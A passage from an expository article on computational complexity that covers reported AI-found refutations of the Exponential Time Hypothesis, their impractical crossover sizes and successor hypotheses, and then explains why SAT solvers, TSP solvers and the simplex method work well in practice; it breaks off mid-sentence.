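The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that tends to zero as n grows. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, that fraction is 0.71 for a million variables, 0.38 for 10^80 variables and 0.16 for 10^1000. It eventually falls below any positive constant c, which contradicts ETH. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is also false.

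Both companies also supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement, so Stefan Szeider checked the statement of OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. By 28 October, the theorists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity over the best running time. A month later, John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

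OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts have to turn into understanding. The complexity theorists Ryan Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to lead that work for the ETH paper. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis.

### How to count without trying every assignment

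In the formula "(x or y) and (y or z)", the two clauses share only y, so each can be replaced by a table with one entry for each value of y. If y is true, both values of x satisfy the first clause, so the entry is 2. If y is false, x must be true, so the entry is 1. The second clause has the same table, with z in place of x. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the number of satisfying assignments, without listing all eight possible assignments.

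Theorists call this contracting a network of tables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's algorithm does it for large formulas, and Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, describe how to set up the network:

1. Every occurrence of a variable gets its own copy, and equality tests check that the copies agree.
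2. The algorithm groups the clauses into clusters. Each cluster has a table with one entry for each setting of the bits it shares with other clusters.
3. The number of satisfying assignments is the sum, over all settings of the shared bits, of the products of matching table entries.

Computing that sum directly is another exhaustive search, with 2^S terms for S shared bits. With three clusters, though, the sum amounts to matrix multiplication, for which fast methods exist. Anthropic's algorithm goes further by replacing a batch of equality tests with an exact sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. In each term, whole groups of clusters can merge with little computation. The merged network is a smaller problem of the same kind, which the algorithm handles the same way.

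This recursion explains the unusual running time. Each level squares the number of clusters, K, that the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. After l levels, K has reached about 2^(2^l) and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 2^(l/2), which equals √(log K) if the logarithm has base 2. K cannot exceed a fixed power of the number of clauses m, so the final exponent is proportional to m/√log m. Formulas with many clauses per variable first go through sparsification, which adds the log log n factor. The method improves slowly, since halving the exponent again requires raising K to its fourth power.

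OpenAI's best bound also comes from contracting a network, but the main part of its preprint uses a different method with a slightly worse running time. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains this method using a formula equivalent to the one above. It replaces y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is adjustable. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "z or z", so the clauses no longer share a variable. Three settings of x and y satisfy the first clause and one setting of z satisfies the second, so the formula has 3 × 1 = 3 satisfying settings.

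As T varies, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T, so its height and slope at T = 1 are enough to calculate the answer, 5, at T = 0. For a larger formula, the total is a polynomial of higher degree, which the algorithm reconstructs from its values and derivatives at several settings of T where the formula almost splits into small groups. Hard formulas never split completely, so each group must also share a few summaries, such as how many of its variables are true. The algorithm then tries every combination of summary values. Its running time depends on how it balances the size of the groups, the number of summaries and the number of derivatives.

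### The sizes at which the new algorithms would win

The crossover point is the input size from which an asymptotically faster algorithm beats the older one. O-notation doesn't show where it is, because it leaves the constant C in 2^(C n log log n / √log n) unspecified. Dias and Lima calculated that this expression falls below the 2^n of exhaustive search at about 10^32 variables if C is 2, and at about 10^126 if C is 3, which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. If C is 1, the expression would be below 2^n at practically every size, but it would fall below the older rate of 1.307^n only at about 10^79 variables.

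The actual constants are much larger. To compute one of its settings, OpenAI's best algorithm takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of variables and clauses, divides it by 131,072, and rounds down. When the result is zero, the algorithm tries every assignment. Szeider found that this happens on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

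The table compares the published estimates. Szeider measured against exhaustive search, as did Dias and Lima. Majdoddin measured against the best older algorithms, which is a stricter test. For scale, the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, or about 2^266.

| Algorithm | Formulas | Size below which it offers no proven gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's best version (Szeider) | all | 2^131,071 variables and clauses |
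| The same, from the constants in its proof (Dias and Lima) | few clauses per variable | about 2^(10^9) variables and clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published (Majdoddin) | one clause per variable | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | one clause per variable | about 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | all | about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

Majdoddin's improvements are large, but even the smallest figure in the table is far beyond the number of atoms in the observable universe. Further tuning won't close the gap. Majdoddin defines a class of "grid algorithms" that includes Anthropic's recursion and its known variations, and proves that the exponent per shared bit is at least 1/log K for all of them. Beating the older methods on general 3-SAT requires an exponent on the order of 10^−4, so log K must be in the thousands. As a result, no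 grid algorithm beats those methods on formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

OpenAI's algorithm lies outside this class. Majdoddin estimates that its crossover point would stay near 2^370,000 even with improvements that seem justified but are unproven. The lower bound also doesn't cover algorithms that merge clusters in certain more complicated patterns. Majdoddin argues that a usable algorithm derived from Anthropic's method would need such patterns, but that they would not be enough on their own.

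In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), the search method inside most practical SAT solvers. By saying "ever", he goes further than Majdoddin's theorem, but Dias and Lima give another reason to expect this. They studied a long chain of clauses, "x1 or not x2", "x2 or not x3" and so on, whose satisfying assignments a simple program can count in linear time. In their cost model, one form of OpenAI's dial method still needs at least 2^(cn^(1/3)) steps on this chain, for some constant c. That form therefore gains little from simple structure, and practical instances often have a lot of it.

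### Which problems become subexponential

A faster 3-SAT algorithm helps with another problem only if that problem can be written as a formula without too many variables. This is easy for 3-colouring. Three variables record each point's colour, and the clauses require every point to have a colour and linked points to have different colours. A network of n points needs only 3n variables, so 3-colouring now has a subexponential algorithm too, and the old ETH bound for it is false.

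The new algorithm does not speed up solving the travelling salesman problem. Recording each city's position in a tour of n cities takes about log n bits, so the formula needs at least n log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the algorithm's running time is about n × √log n × log log n, which makes it slower than Bellman's method, which takes roughly 2^n steps.

Subset Sum, the problem of choosing some of n numbers so that they add up to a target, has the same difficulty. Its hard instances use numbers of about n binary digits, and checking the addition takes on the order of n^2 extra variables for the carries. The best algorithm still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Fortnow points out that subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The October algorithms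 are far slower than that.

Majdoddin noticed that Anthropic's recursion can also count how many assignments satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j, if the tables contain whole numbers that track violated clauses. On formulas with few clauses per variable, this takes subexponential time, which refutes a separate assumption called the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis.

A lower exponential rate can be more useful in practice than a subexponential bound. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) studies the problem of connecting all points of a network by a tree with as many end points as possible. It lowers the best rate from 1.8139^n to 1.6991^n, where n is the number of points. Ignoring polynomial factors, 10^15 steps are then enough for networks of 65 points instead of 58.

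### What replaced ETH

Hundreds of published lower bounds, perhaps thousands, had relied on ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them still hold, almost unchanged, under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH states that for every ε above 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)).

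The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because dividing n by √log n reduces it by less than dividing it by any fixed positive power of n. SH rules out an exponent of n^0.99 but allows n/√log n. Brunner and colleagues also prove that SH is equivalent to a statement about variables that researchers had begun to call Weak ETH: no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)).

Bounds carry over to other problems much as they did before. If a reduction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into an instance of size about (n + m)^b, then under SH no algorithm solves the second problem in time 2^(O(N^(1/b−ε))) on instances of size N. Here is a selection from their list of old and new bounds, leaving out polynomial factors:

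| Problem | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under SH, for every ε above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) |
| 3-colouring with n points | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) |
| Hamilton cycle in a planar network of n points | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) |
| Travelling salesman with n points in the plane | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) |
| k × k Clique | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(O(k^(1−ε))) |

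For instances of ordinary size the loss is small, since n^0.99 is still 933 when n is 1,000. But SH cannot distinguish exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor, as the last row shows. In k × k Clique, the task is to pick one point from each row of a k-by-k grid so that every two chosen points are linked. Trying every choice takes about 2^(k log k) steps, and ETH had implied that this was essentially the best possible. Szeider proposes keeping that bound as a separate hypothesis, because the new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to refute it.

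Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts from the standard assumption that no algorithm for the general clique problem finds k mutually linked points among n in time F(k) × n^c, where F is computable and the exponent c is the same for every k. Molter uses it to recover many of the old bounds and prove seven more, with some technical restrictions on the algorithms they exclude. Szeider's hypothesis implies this assumption, so Molter's assumption is the safer of the two.

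A related assumption to SETH, for formulas with clauses of unlimited length, also remains open. It states that no algorithm can decide whether such a formula with n variables is satisfiable in 2^((1−ε)n) time, up to a polynomial factor in the number of clauses, for any fixed ε > 0. The October algorithms don't refute it because they require a fixed clause length.

None of these successor hypotheses has been proved. The main evidence for them is that no better algorithm is known, which was also much of the evidence for ETH until October. Brunner and colleagues include a section on still weaker hypotheses in case SH is false.

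### Assumptions about problems in P

Two other assumptions were refuted in the same period, both about problems already solvable in polynomial time. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. A well-known method takes about n^2 steps, and many theorists believed that no algorithm could lower the exponent. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the corresponding belief was that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 3. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger at Computational Complexity, reports in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic obtained algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths with integer weights.

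The gains are tiny at any realistic size. For a billion integers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6% below n^2. Even with no additional overhead, the new method would halve the running time only when n reaches 2^1250. As with ETH, the refutation matters mainly because theorists had built other results on the assumption. Gasarch counts roughly 15 to 20 problems tied to 3SUM by reductions in both directions, and a similar number tied to shortest paths. All of them now have slightly faster algorithms. He suggests exponents of 1.5 and 2.5 as possible new barriers, "at least until AI gives" an algorithm that breaks them as well.

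His post also bears somewhat on how much these failures should weaken confidence in P ≠ NP. About two years earlier, he had written down his reasons for believing each assumption. For 3SUM, shortest paths and ETH, his main evidence was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. He had the same evidence for P ≠ NP, but found another reason more compelling: a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. He wished for a comparable theorem about the other three but doubted that one existed. The October results weaken the argument from failed attempts but leave his main reason for believing P ≠ NP intact.

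OpenAI also improved an important upper bound, the one for matrix multiplication, without refuting a hardness assumption. The schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps to multiply two n × n matrices. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports an algorithm with an exponent of 2.25 plus an arbitrarily small amount, with a proof in Lean. The algorithm was part of a release of 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a hardness assumption about approximation. Fortnow adds that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given and that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to being resolved.

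### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson described them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs have versions in Lean.

The theorem compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine products that take one entry from each row and column, but the permanent adds them all while the determinant subtracts half of them. The determinant can be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications, but the new proofs show that the permanent needs more than any polynomial number.

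This does not settle P versus NP, because an ordinary program can do more than add and multiply. It can also inspect single digits, compare values and use the results to choose its next step. For example, the last binary digit of the permanent of a whole-number matrix is easy to find. The determinant has the same last digit, because it differs from the permanent only in the signs of some terms, and changing a sign never changes whether a total is odd or even. A fast SAT algorithm could work with bits in ways that the theorem doesn't cover.

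Theorists knew of an implication in the opposite direction. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, a strong form of P ≠ NP, which also excludes small circuits designed separately for each input size, implies VP ≠ VNP. Under that hypothesis, the new result is therefore necessary for the strong form of P ≠ NP, but falls well short of proving it.

### P versus NP after the autumn of 2026

P versus NP itself was still open when Fortnow wrote about it on Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026. Part of the explanation is that theorists have proved that three broad types of argument cannot settle it. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, lists these barriers with their discoverers:

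- Relativization (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975): many arguments would work equally well if all programs could consult the same outside source of answers, but P equals NP with some such sources and differs from it with others.
- Natural proofs (Razborov and Rudich, 1994): an argument that finds an easily tested property shared by most functions but by none with small circuits would also break widely trusted cryptography.
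- Algebrization (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008): the first barrier still applies to arguments that also replace logical formulas with polynomials.

Showing that some problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size would prove P ≠ NP. According to Maier, the best lower bounds for explicit functions on general circuits are only a little above three gates per input.

On 22 November, AI agents began a public attempt to resolve P versus NP at pequalnp.com, a site run by the design-tool company Brilliant. Some agents look for proofs or counterexamples, others check each approach against the three barriers, and a result counts only if Lean accepts it. After about twenty hours, 117 agents had produced 457 checked lemmas and refuted five claims. One typical lemma states that a certain kind of internal wire in a smallest possible circuit can feed at most two gates. The search for a fast algorithm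 for an NP-complete problem had produced three refuted claims and no checked results. Maier notes that the number of lemmas does not measure how close the agents are to a solution, and that none of the six approaches had yet reached a checked milestone.

Fortnow does not expect to see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Such a proof would have to show, among other things, that no set of neural network weights solves the clique problem efficiently, and he thinks this needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon.

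A reader named Patrick objected in the comments that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months or days. If so, Fortnow's confidence amounts to confidence that people could not solve the problem in several hundred years. Patrick cites the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. It must once have looked hopeless for much the same reason, since a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it.

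Fortnow's past predictions give the objection some weight. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and in his November post he admits he had not imagined that it would find the proofs itself within five years. He no longer predicts what AI will prove next, except for P versus NP. The three barriers don't settle the matter, because they rule out only particular types of argument and a new technique could avoid all of them. Patrick claims less than the objection might suggest. He thinks it reasonable to be confident that today's AI will not resolve P versus NP, though he is not entirely sure even of that.

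## Why solvers succeed on instances from practice

SAT solvers, programs that decide exactly whether a logical formula can be satisfied, routinely solve industrial formulas with millions of variables, although SAT is NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it allows for this, but it doesn't explain which instances are easy or why. Fortnow (2025) writes in *AI and Intro Theory* that NP-completeness is no longer a reason to give up but "a starting point to try other approaches".

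### How clause learning works

Most practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a method from the mid-1990s. It extends an older search called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, which sets one variable at a time and backtracks when a clause fails. As Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, explain, CDCL also adds a new clause at each failure to record its cause. Here is a formula with six variables and therefore 64 possible assignments:

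1. not c or d
2. not a or not c or e
3. not d or not e
4. c or f
5. not a or c or not f
6. a or b

A run might go as follows:

- Decide: the solver guesses that a is true, then b, then c.
- Propagate: clause 1 can now hold only if d is true, and clause 2 only if e is true, so the solver sets both without guessing.
- Conflict: clause 3 fails, because d and e are both true.
- Learn: combining clause 3 with clause 2 eliminates e and gives "not a or not c or not d". Combining that with clause 1 eliminates d and gives "not a or not c", which the solver stores as clause 7.
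- Jump back: clause 7 doesn't mention b, so the solver undoes its guesses for both c and b and keeps only a. Clause 7 then forces c to be false.
- Second conflict: clause 4 forces f to be true, and clause 5 fails. Combining clauses 5, 4 and 7 gives "not a".
- Finish: a is now false for good, and clause 6 forces b to be true. The solver guesses that c is true, which makes d true and e false, and every clause holds.

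Clause 7 rules out 16 of the 64 assignments, and "not a" rules out 32. With the same guesses, DPLL would have met both conflicts twice, first with b true and then with b false, although b played no part in either. On some families of formulas the gap between CDCL and DPLL is exponential, according to *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026).

Solvers also restart periodically, dropping all their current guesses but keeping the learned clauses, so the search can begin again with different variables. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, compared restart policies on 2,145 formulas from SAGE, a tool that searches software for bugs. The solver took 18.1 seconds on average without restarts, 8.6 seconds with a standard schedule and 6.1 seconds when it restarted after every conflict.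 They don't expect the same ranking on every kind of formula.

### How many formulas solvers finish

The SAT Competition compares solvers on a fresh selection of formulas. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best sequential solver solved 327 of 400 formulas, or 82%, within 5,000 seconds each. The best parallel solver solved 337 within 1,000 seconds each. In the sequential track, a solver that reports "unsatisfiable" must also supply a proof, and a separate program has up to 45,000 seconds to check it.

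In 2026 the sequential winner finished 276 formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob. Mallob finished 300 with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds, which is five times as much total processor time per formula. The SAT Competition planned to use 300 to 600 formulas that year, according to its *Competition Tracks*, so the counts are not comparable with those of 2025.

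*On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that the largest industrial formulas solvers handle contain tens of millions of variables and clauses. Size can still be an obstacle. At the 2025 competition, several runs crashed when the solver's memory use reached 20 gigabytes, and some formulas were so large that just reading them in caused trouble.

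These solve rates don't show how often an engineer's formula is solvable, because the organisers avoid very easy and very hard formulas. SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* requires each team in the main track to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten must take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute, but the team's own solver must be able to solve them within an hour.

A solve rate also doesn't show how solving time grows with instance size. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured this growth for bounded model checking, a common method of verifying hardware. Engineers write K steps of a circuit's operation as one formula, which is satisfiable if the circuit can reach a faulty state in that many steps. They ran the CDCL solver CaDiCaL, with its simplification steps turned off, on 766 families of these formulas, each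 with K going from 1 to 100, for 76,600 formulas in total. Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, faster than linearly but polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148. The other 17 fit none of these categories.

Curves fitted to a hundred sizes therefore suggest that growth was polynomial in 78% of the families and exponential in 19%. In November 2026, Fortnow asked on the blog Computational Complexity what P = NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do. One answer may be checking the circuits in those 148 families to greater depth, unless a solver with all its features switched on can already do this.

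### Backdoors and other measures of structure

Most researchers think industrial formulas have hidden structure that solvers exploit. Szeider (2022) distinguishes measures of this structure that guarantee a fast algorithm whenever they are small from measures that only correlate with solving time. A satisfactory explanation would need a measure that does both.

Backdoors are of the kind that comes with a guarantee. *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) defines a backdoor as a set of variables that can be set so that a fast simplification procedure solves the rest of the formula. In a strong backdoor, every setting of the variables allows this, so a strong backdoor can also help prove a formula unsatisfiable. In the six-variable formula above, c alone is a backdoor, because setting it to true forces d, e, a and b in turn. A solver that first set c to true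 would have met no conflict.

A logistics-planning formula with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of 12 variables. Anyone who knew which 12 they were could solve the formula by trying at most 4,096 settings of those variables. Four other formulas from practice had backdoors of 14 to 53 variables, at most about 1% of each formula's variables.

Finding the backdoor is harder, because there are about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 of the 6,783 variables. Williams and colleagues prove that searching all sets in order of size is still faster than trying all 2^n assignments to n variables if the backdoor contains less than about 23% of them. Their polynomial-time result also requires a heuristic that is good at picking backdoor variables, frequent restarts, and a backdoor no larger than about log n. With logarithms to base 2, log n is 12.7 for the logistics formula, so its backdoor of 12 variables is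 just small enough.

Zulkoski and colleagues tested how well backdoors and several other measures predict solving time on about 7,000 formulas. The table gives the adjusted R² for each set of measures, which is the share of the variation in the logarithm of solving time that the set accounts for, adjusted for the number of measures. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Measures used for prediction | Industrial formulas from many sources | SAGE formulas |
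|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| The same, with communities | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| The same, with treewidth | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| The same, with ordinary backdoors | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| The same, with backdoors that allow for learning and restarts | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| The same, with backbones (variables that have one value in all solutions) | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Best combination of five measures | 0.29 | 0.93 |

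Ordinary backdoors in the industrial formulas averaged only 3% of the variables, but their size barely predicted solving time. Some measures take longer to compute than the formula takes to solve, so the rows use different subsets of the formulas. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the difference between the columns is large. When all the formulas came from one tool, formula size alone predicted solving time well, but across many sources even the best combination of measures left most of the variation in solving time unexplained.

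Treewidth measures how closely a network resembles a tree. Here the network links any two variables that share a clause. Dynamic programming, which works through the network piece by piece and stores tables of partial results, takes time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the formula's size. Zhang and colleagues point out that low treewidth can't explain CDCL's results. Model-checking formulas form a chain in which each step of the circuit links only to the next, so dynamic programming would scale linearly with K on all 766 families, though possibly with an enormous constant factor. CDCL scaled exponentially on 148 of them.

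### Communities of variables

Formulas from engineering often divide into communities, groups of variables that share many clauses with each other and few with the rest. Modularity measures this by comparing the share of links inside communities with the share expected by chance. Its maximum is close to 1. In data from Zulkoski and colleagues, it averaged 0.75 for industrial formulas and 0.14 for random ones.

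SAT remains NP-hard even on highly modular formulas, as Mull and colleagues show with a short construction. They take any formula and add a new variable x, along with every clause of the form "x or y or z" for two old variables y and z. Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so these clauses don't affect whether the formula is satisfiable, but they link every variable to every other. They then combine 100 copies of the result that share no variables. Each copy is a community with no links to the others, so the modularity is at least 0.99, and the combined formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is.

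This construction is artificial, so Mull and colleagues also studied a random model that other researchers designed to imitate industrial formulas. When formulas from this model have few communities, CDCL almost always needs exponential time to refute the unsatisfiable ones, even if their modularity is high.

Li and colleagues went further by repeatedly splitting communities into smaller ones. A model with 49 measures of this hierarchy, trained on formulas from several sources, reached an R² of 0.83. It did worst on cryptographic formulas, at 0.48. Before training, they removed every formula that took more than 5,000 seconds, so the score is weak evidence that the model can distinguish formulas a solver can handle from those it can't. In formulas they generated themselves, enlarging the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from five seconds to more than 5,000.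 They also found formulas with a good hierarchy that CDCL can't refute in polynomial time, so a good hierarchy doesn't guarantee fast solving either.

### Looking at the solver's reasoning

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers*, a book chapter by Ganesh and Vardi (2020), takes its title from the puzzle of why solvers succeed on instances from practice. The scaling study by Zhang and colleagues, including Ganesh and Vardi, suggests that no single measure has predicted solving time because measures such as treewidth and modularity describe the formula but not how the solver uses its structure. Modularity, for instance, was high in both the linear and the exponential families.

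*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) proposes a measure based on the reasoning itself. A proofdoor splits an unsatisfiable formula into ordered chunks and attaches a summary to each boundary. The summary uses only variables that occur on both sides of the boundary, follows from the chunks before it and contradicts the chunks after it. In model checking, the summary could be a statement about the circuit's state after ten steps, such as "the counter is below 6". The solver can then reason about later steps without the details of the first ten.

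Suppose the formula has n variables and k chunks, each summary has at most c clauses, and each of those clauses depends on at most s clauses of the previous summary. Let w be the largest pathwidth of a chunk, a version of treewidth that measures resemblance to a chain. Singh and colleagues prove that the formula then has a refutation of size on the order of

n × 3^(w+s) × k × c.

If w and s grow no faster than log n, and c and k no faster than n, this is polynomial. They also prove that an idealised CDCL solver, which always guesses correctly, finds such a refutation in polynomial time.

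Zhang and colleagues looked for proofdoors in the model-checking formulas. In the linear families, CaDiCaL usually derived small summaries one after another. In the exponential families, the sampled summaries grew exponentially, and the solver typically didn't derive them in order. The researchers also scrambled some easy formulas, which changed the solver's initial variable order. The summaries grew and solving slowed down. Scrambling doesn't alter a formula's logical structure, so treewidth and modularity can't explain the slowdown.

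Proofdoors are the best current explanation for this class of formulas, but they are of little use for prediction because the measure is NP-hard to compute and applies only to unsatisfiable formulas. Singh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a family of formulas has polynomial-size proofs.

### Formulas that defeat clause learning

Each learning step in the example above combined two clauses by a rule called resolution, which derives "w or u" from "v or w" and "not v or u". A series of such steps that ends in a contradiction is a resolution refutation. When a CDCL solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its learned clauses amount to such a refutation. Mull and colleagues note that the solver therefore needs at least as many steps as the shortest refutation, whatever heuristics it uses to pick variables or restart.

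The pigeonhole formulas are hard for this reason. They state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. Each formula has one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, one clause per pigeon requiring it to be in some hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons forbidding them to share it. With 20 holes, the formula has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, which is tiny by industrial standards. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n.

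This lower bound doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because it concerns one method of proof. If P equalled NP, some other algorithm would solve these formulas quickly, but plain CDCL would still be slow. Such formulas can appear in practical problems, such as when a timetable has to fit 21 simultaneous classes into 20 rooms. Random formulas near the threshold between satisfiable and unsatisfiable also lack short resolution refutations.

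Simple counting shows that 21 pigeons don't fit into 20 holes, but resolution is very bad at counting. A proof system that works with inequalities can do it easily. If true is 1 and false is 0, each pigeon's variables must add up to at least 1, so all the variables together add up to at least 21. Each hole's variables can add up to at most 1, so the total is at most 20. Even if the input only forbids each pair of pigeons from sharing a hole, the cutting planes system can derive the limit for each hole in polynomially many steps.

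New variables can also shorten proofs. In 1976 Stephen Cook found short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas in extended resolution, which lets the prover introduce new variables as abbreviations. If a pigeon other than the last is in the last hole, the proof moves it to the last pigeon's hole. It then removes the last pigeon and the last hole, and describes the new arrangement with a new variable for each pair of remaining pigeon and hole. Repeating this leaves two pigeons and one hole. Solvers have difficulty identifying which of the many possible abbreviations are useful.

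A third remedy uses the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable. Extra clauses can fix their order, so that the solver doesn't have to refute every rearrangement separately. These clauses don't follow from the formula by resolution, so Haken's bound no longer applies. SAtRes reports that the 2026 sequential winner combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that adds such clauses, and that Mallob used Satsuma in the parallel tracks it won.

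Switching algorithms can make a hard instance easy. A Tseitin formula specifies, for each point in a network, whether the number of its links that are switched on must be odd or even, and these requirements cannot all be met. Resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove this when the network is well connected. But the requirements are linear equations in which only odd and even matter, so eliminating one unknown at a time exposes the contradiction in polynomial time. A person or an AI system that recognises what the formula represents can therefore solve large instances that resolution could not finish on any amount of hardware.

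### Exact tours through 85,900 cities

Solvers for the travelling salesman problem have had comparable success with different methods. Bellman's algorithm, which has the best known worst-case guarantee, can handle about 39 cities in 10^15 steps. In 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points from a chip-making application and proved that it was the shortest. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

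Their program, Concorde, gives each pair of cities a variable that is 1 if the tour uses that link and 0 otherwise. Every city must have exactly two links. Concorde first allows the variables to be fractions between 0 and 1, which turns the task into a linear program, a problem of minimising a sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Every real tour satisfies the constraints of this easier problem, so the problem's minimum can't exceed the length of the shortest tour.

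For six cities in two groups of three, with distance 1 within a group and 10 between groups, the linear program's answer is two separate triangles with total length 6, which is not a tour. The solver then adds a cutting plane, an inequality that every tour satisfies but the current answer violates. Here, the inequality requires at least two links between the groups. The minimum rises to 24, with four links of length 1 and two of length 10. A tour of that length exists, so it must be the shortest.

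There are exponentially many possible cutting planes, but the program adds only those that the current answer violates. When it finds no more useful ones, it uses a method called branch and bound. It picks a link and considers the tours that use that link separately from those that don't. If the lower bound for one of these branches is at least the length of a known tour, the program discards that branch.

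The amount of branching that remains depends on how close the linear program's minimum is to the length of the shortest tour, and no theorem guarantees that it will be close on practical maps. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong have constructed 200-city instances that take Concorde several days to solve, over a million times as long as a standard test instance of similar size.

### The simplex method and smoothed analysis

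Concorde solves its linear programs with the simplex method, which is also usually much faster in practice than in the worst case. The permitted solutions of a linear program form a many-sided shape, and the best value occurs at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the value each time. In practice it usually needs few moves, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed slightly squashed cubes in n dimensions on which a standard version of the method visits all 2^n corners. Linear programming is in P, so the exponential running time comes from the method.

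Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explained why such cases rarely cause trouble. For each input they take the average running time after adding a little random noise to its numbers, and then look for the input with the highest average. If T is the running time, g is random noise from the normal distribution and σ sets its size, the smoothed running time is

the maximum over all inputs x of the average of T(x + σg).

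Smoothed analysis adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each input and measures an algorithm's expected running time on the worst input. When σ is zero this is worst-case analysis, and as σ grows it approaches an average over random inputs. Spielman and Teng proved that for a version of the simplex method, this expected time is polynomial in the input size and 1/σ. The hard inputs are therefore so isolated that slight measurement errors in the data would normally be enough to avoid them.

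Their original bound, for d variables and n constraints, was of the order σ^(−30) × d^55 × n^86, which is polynomial but useless as an estimate. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, lowered it to

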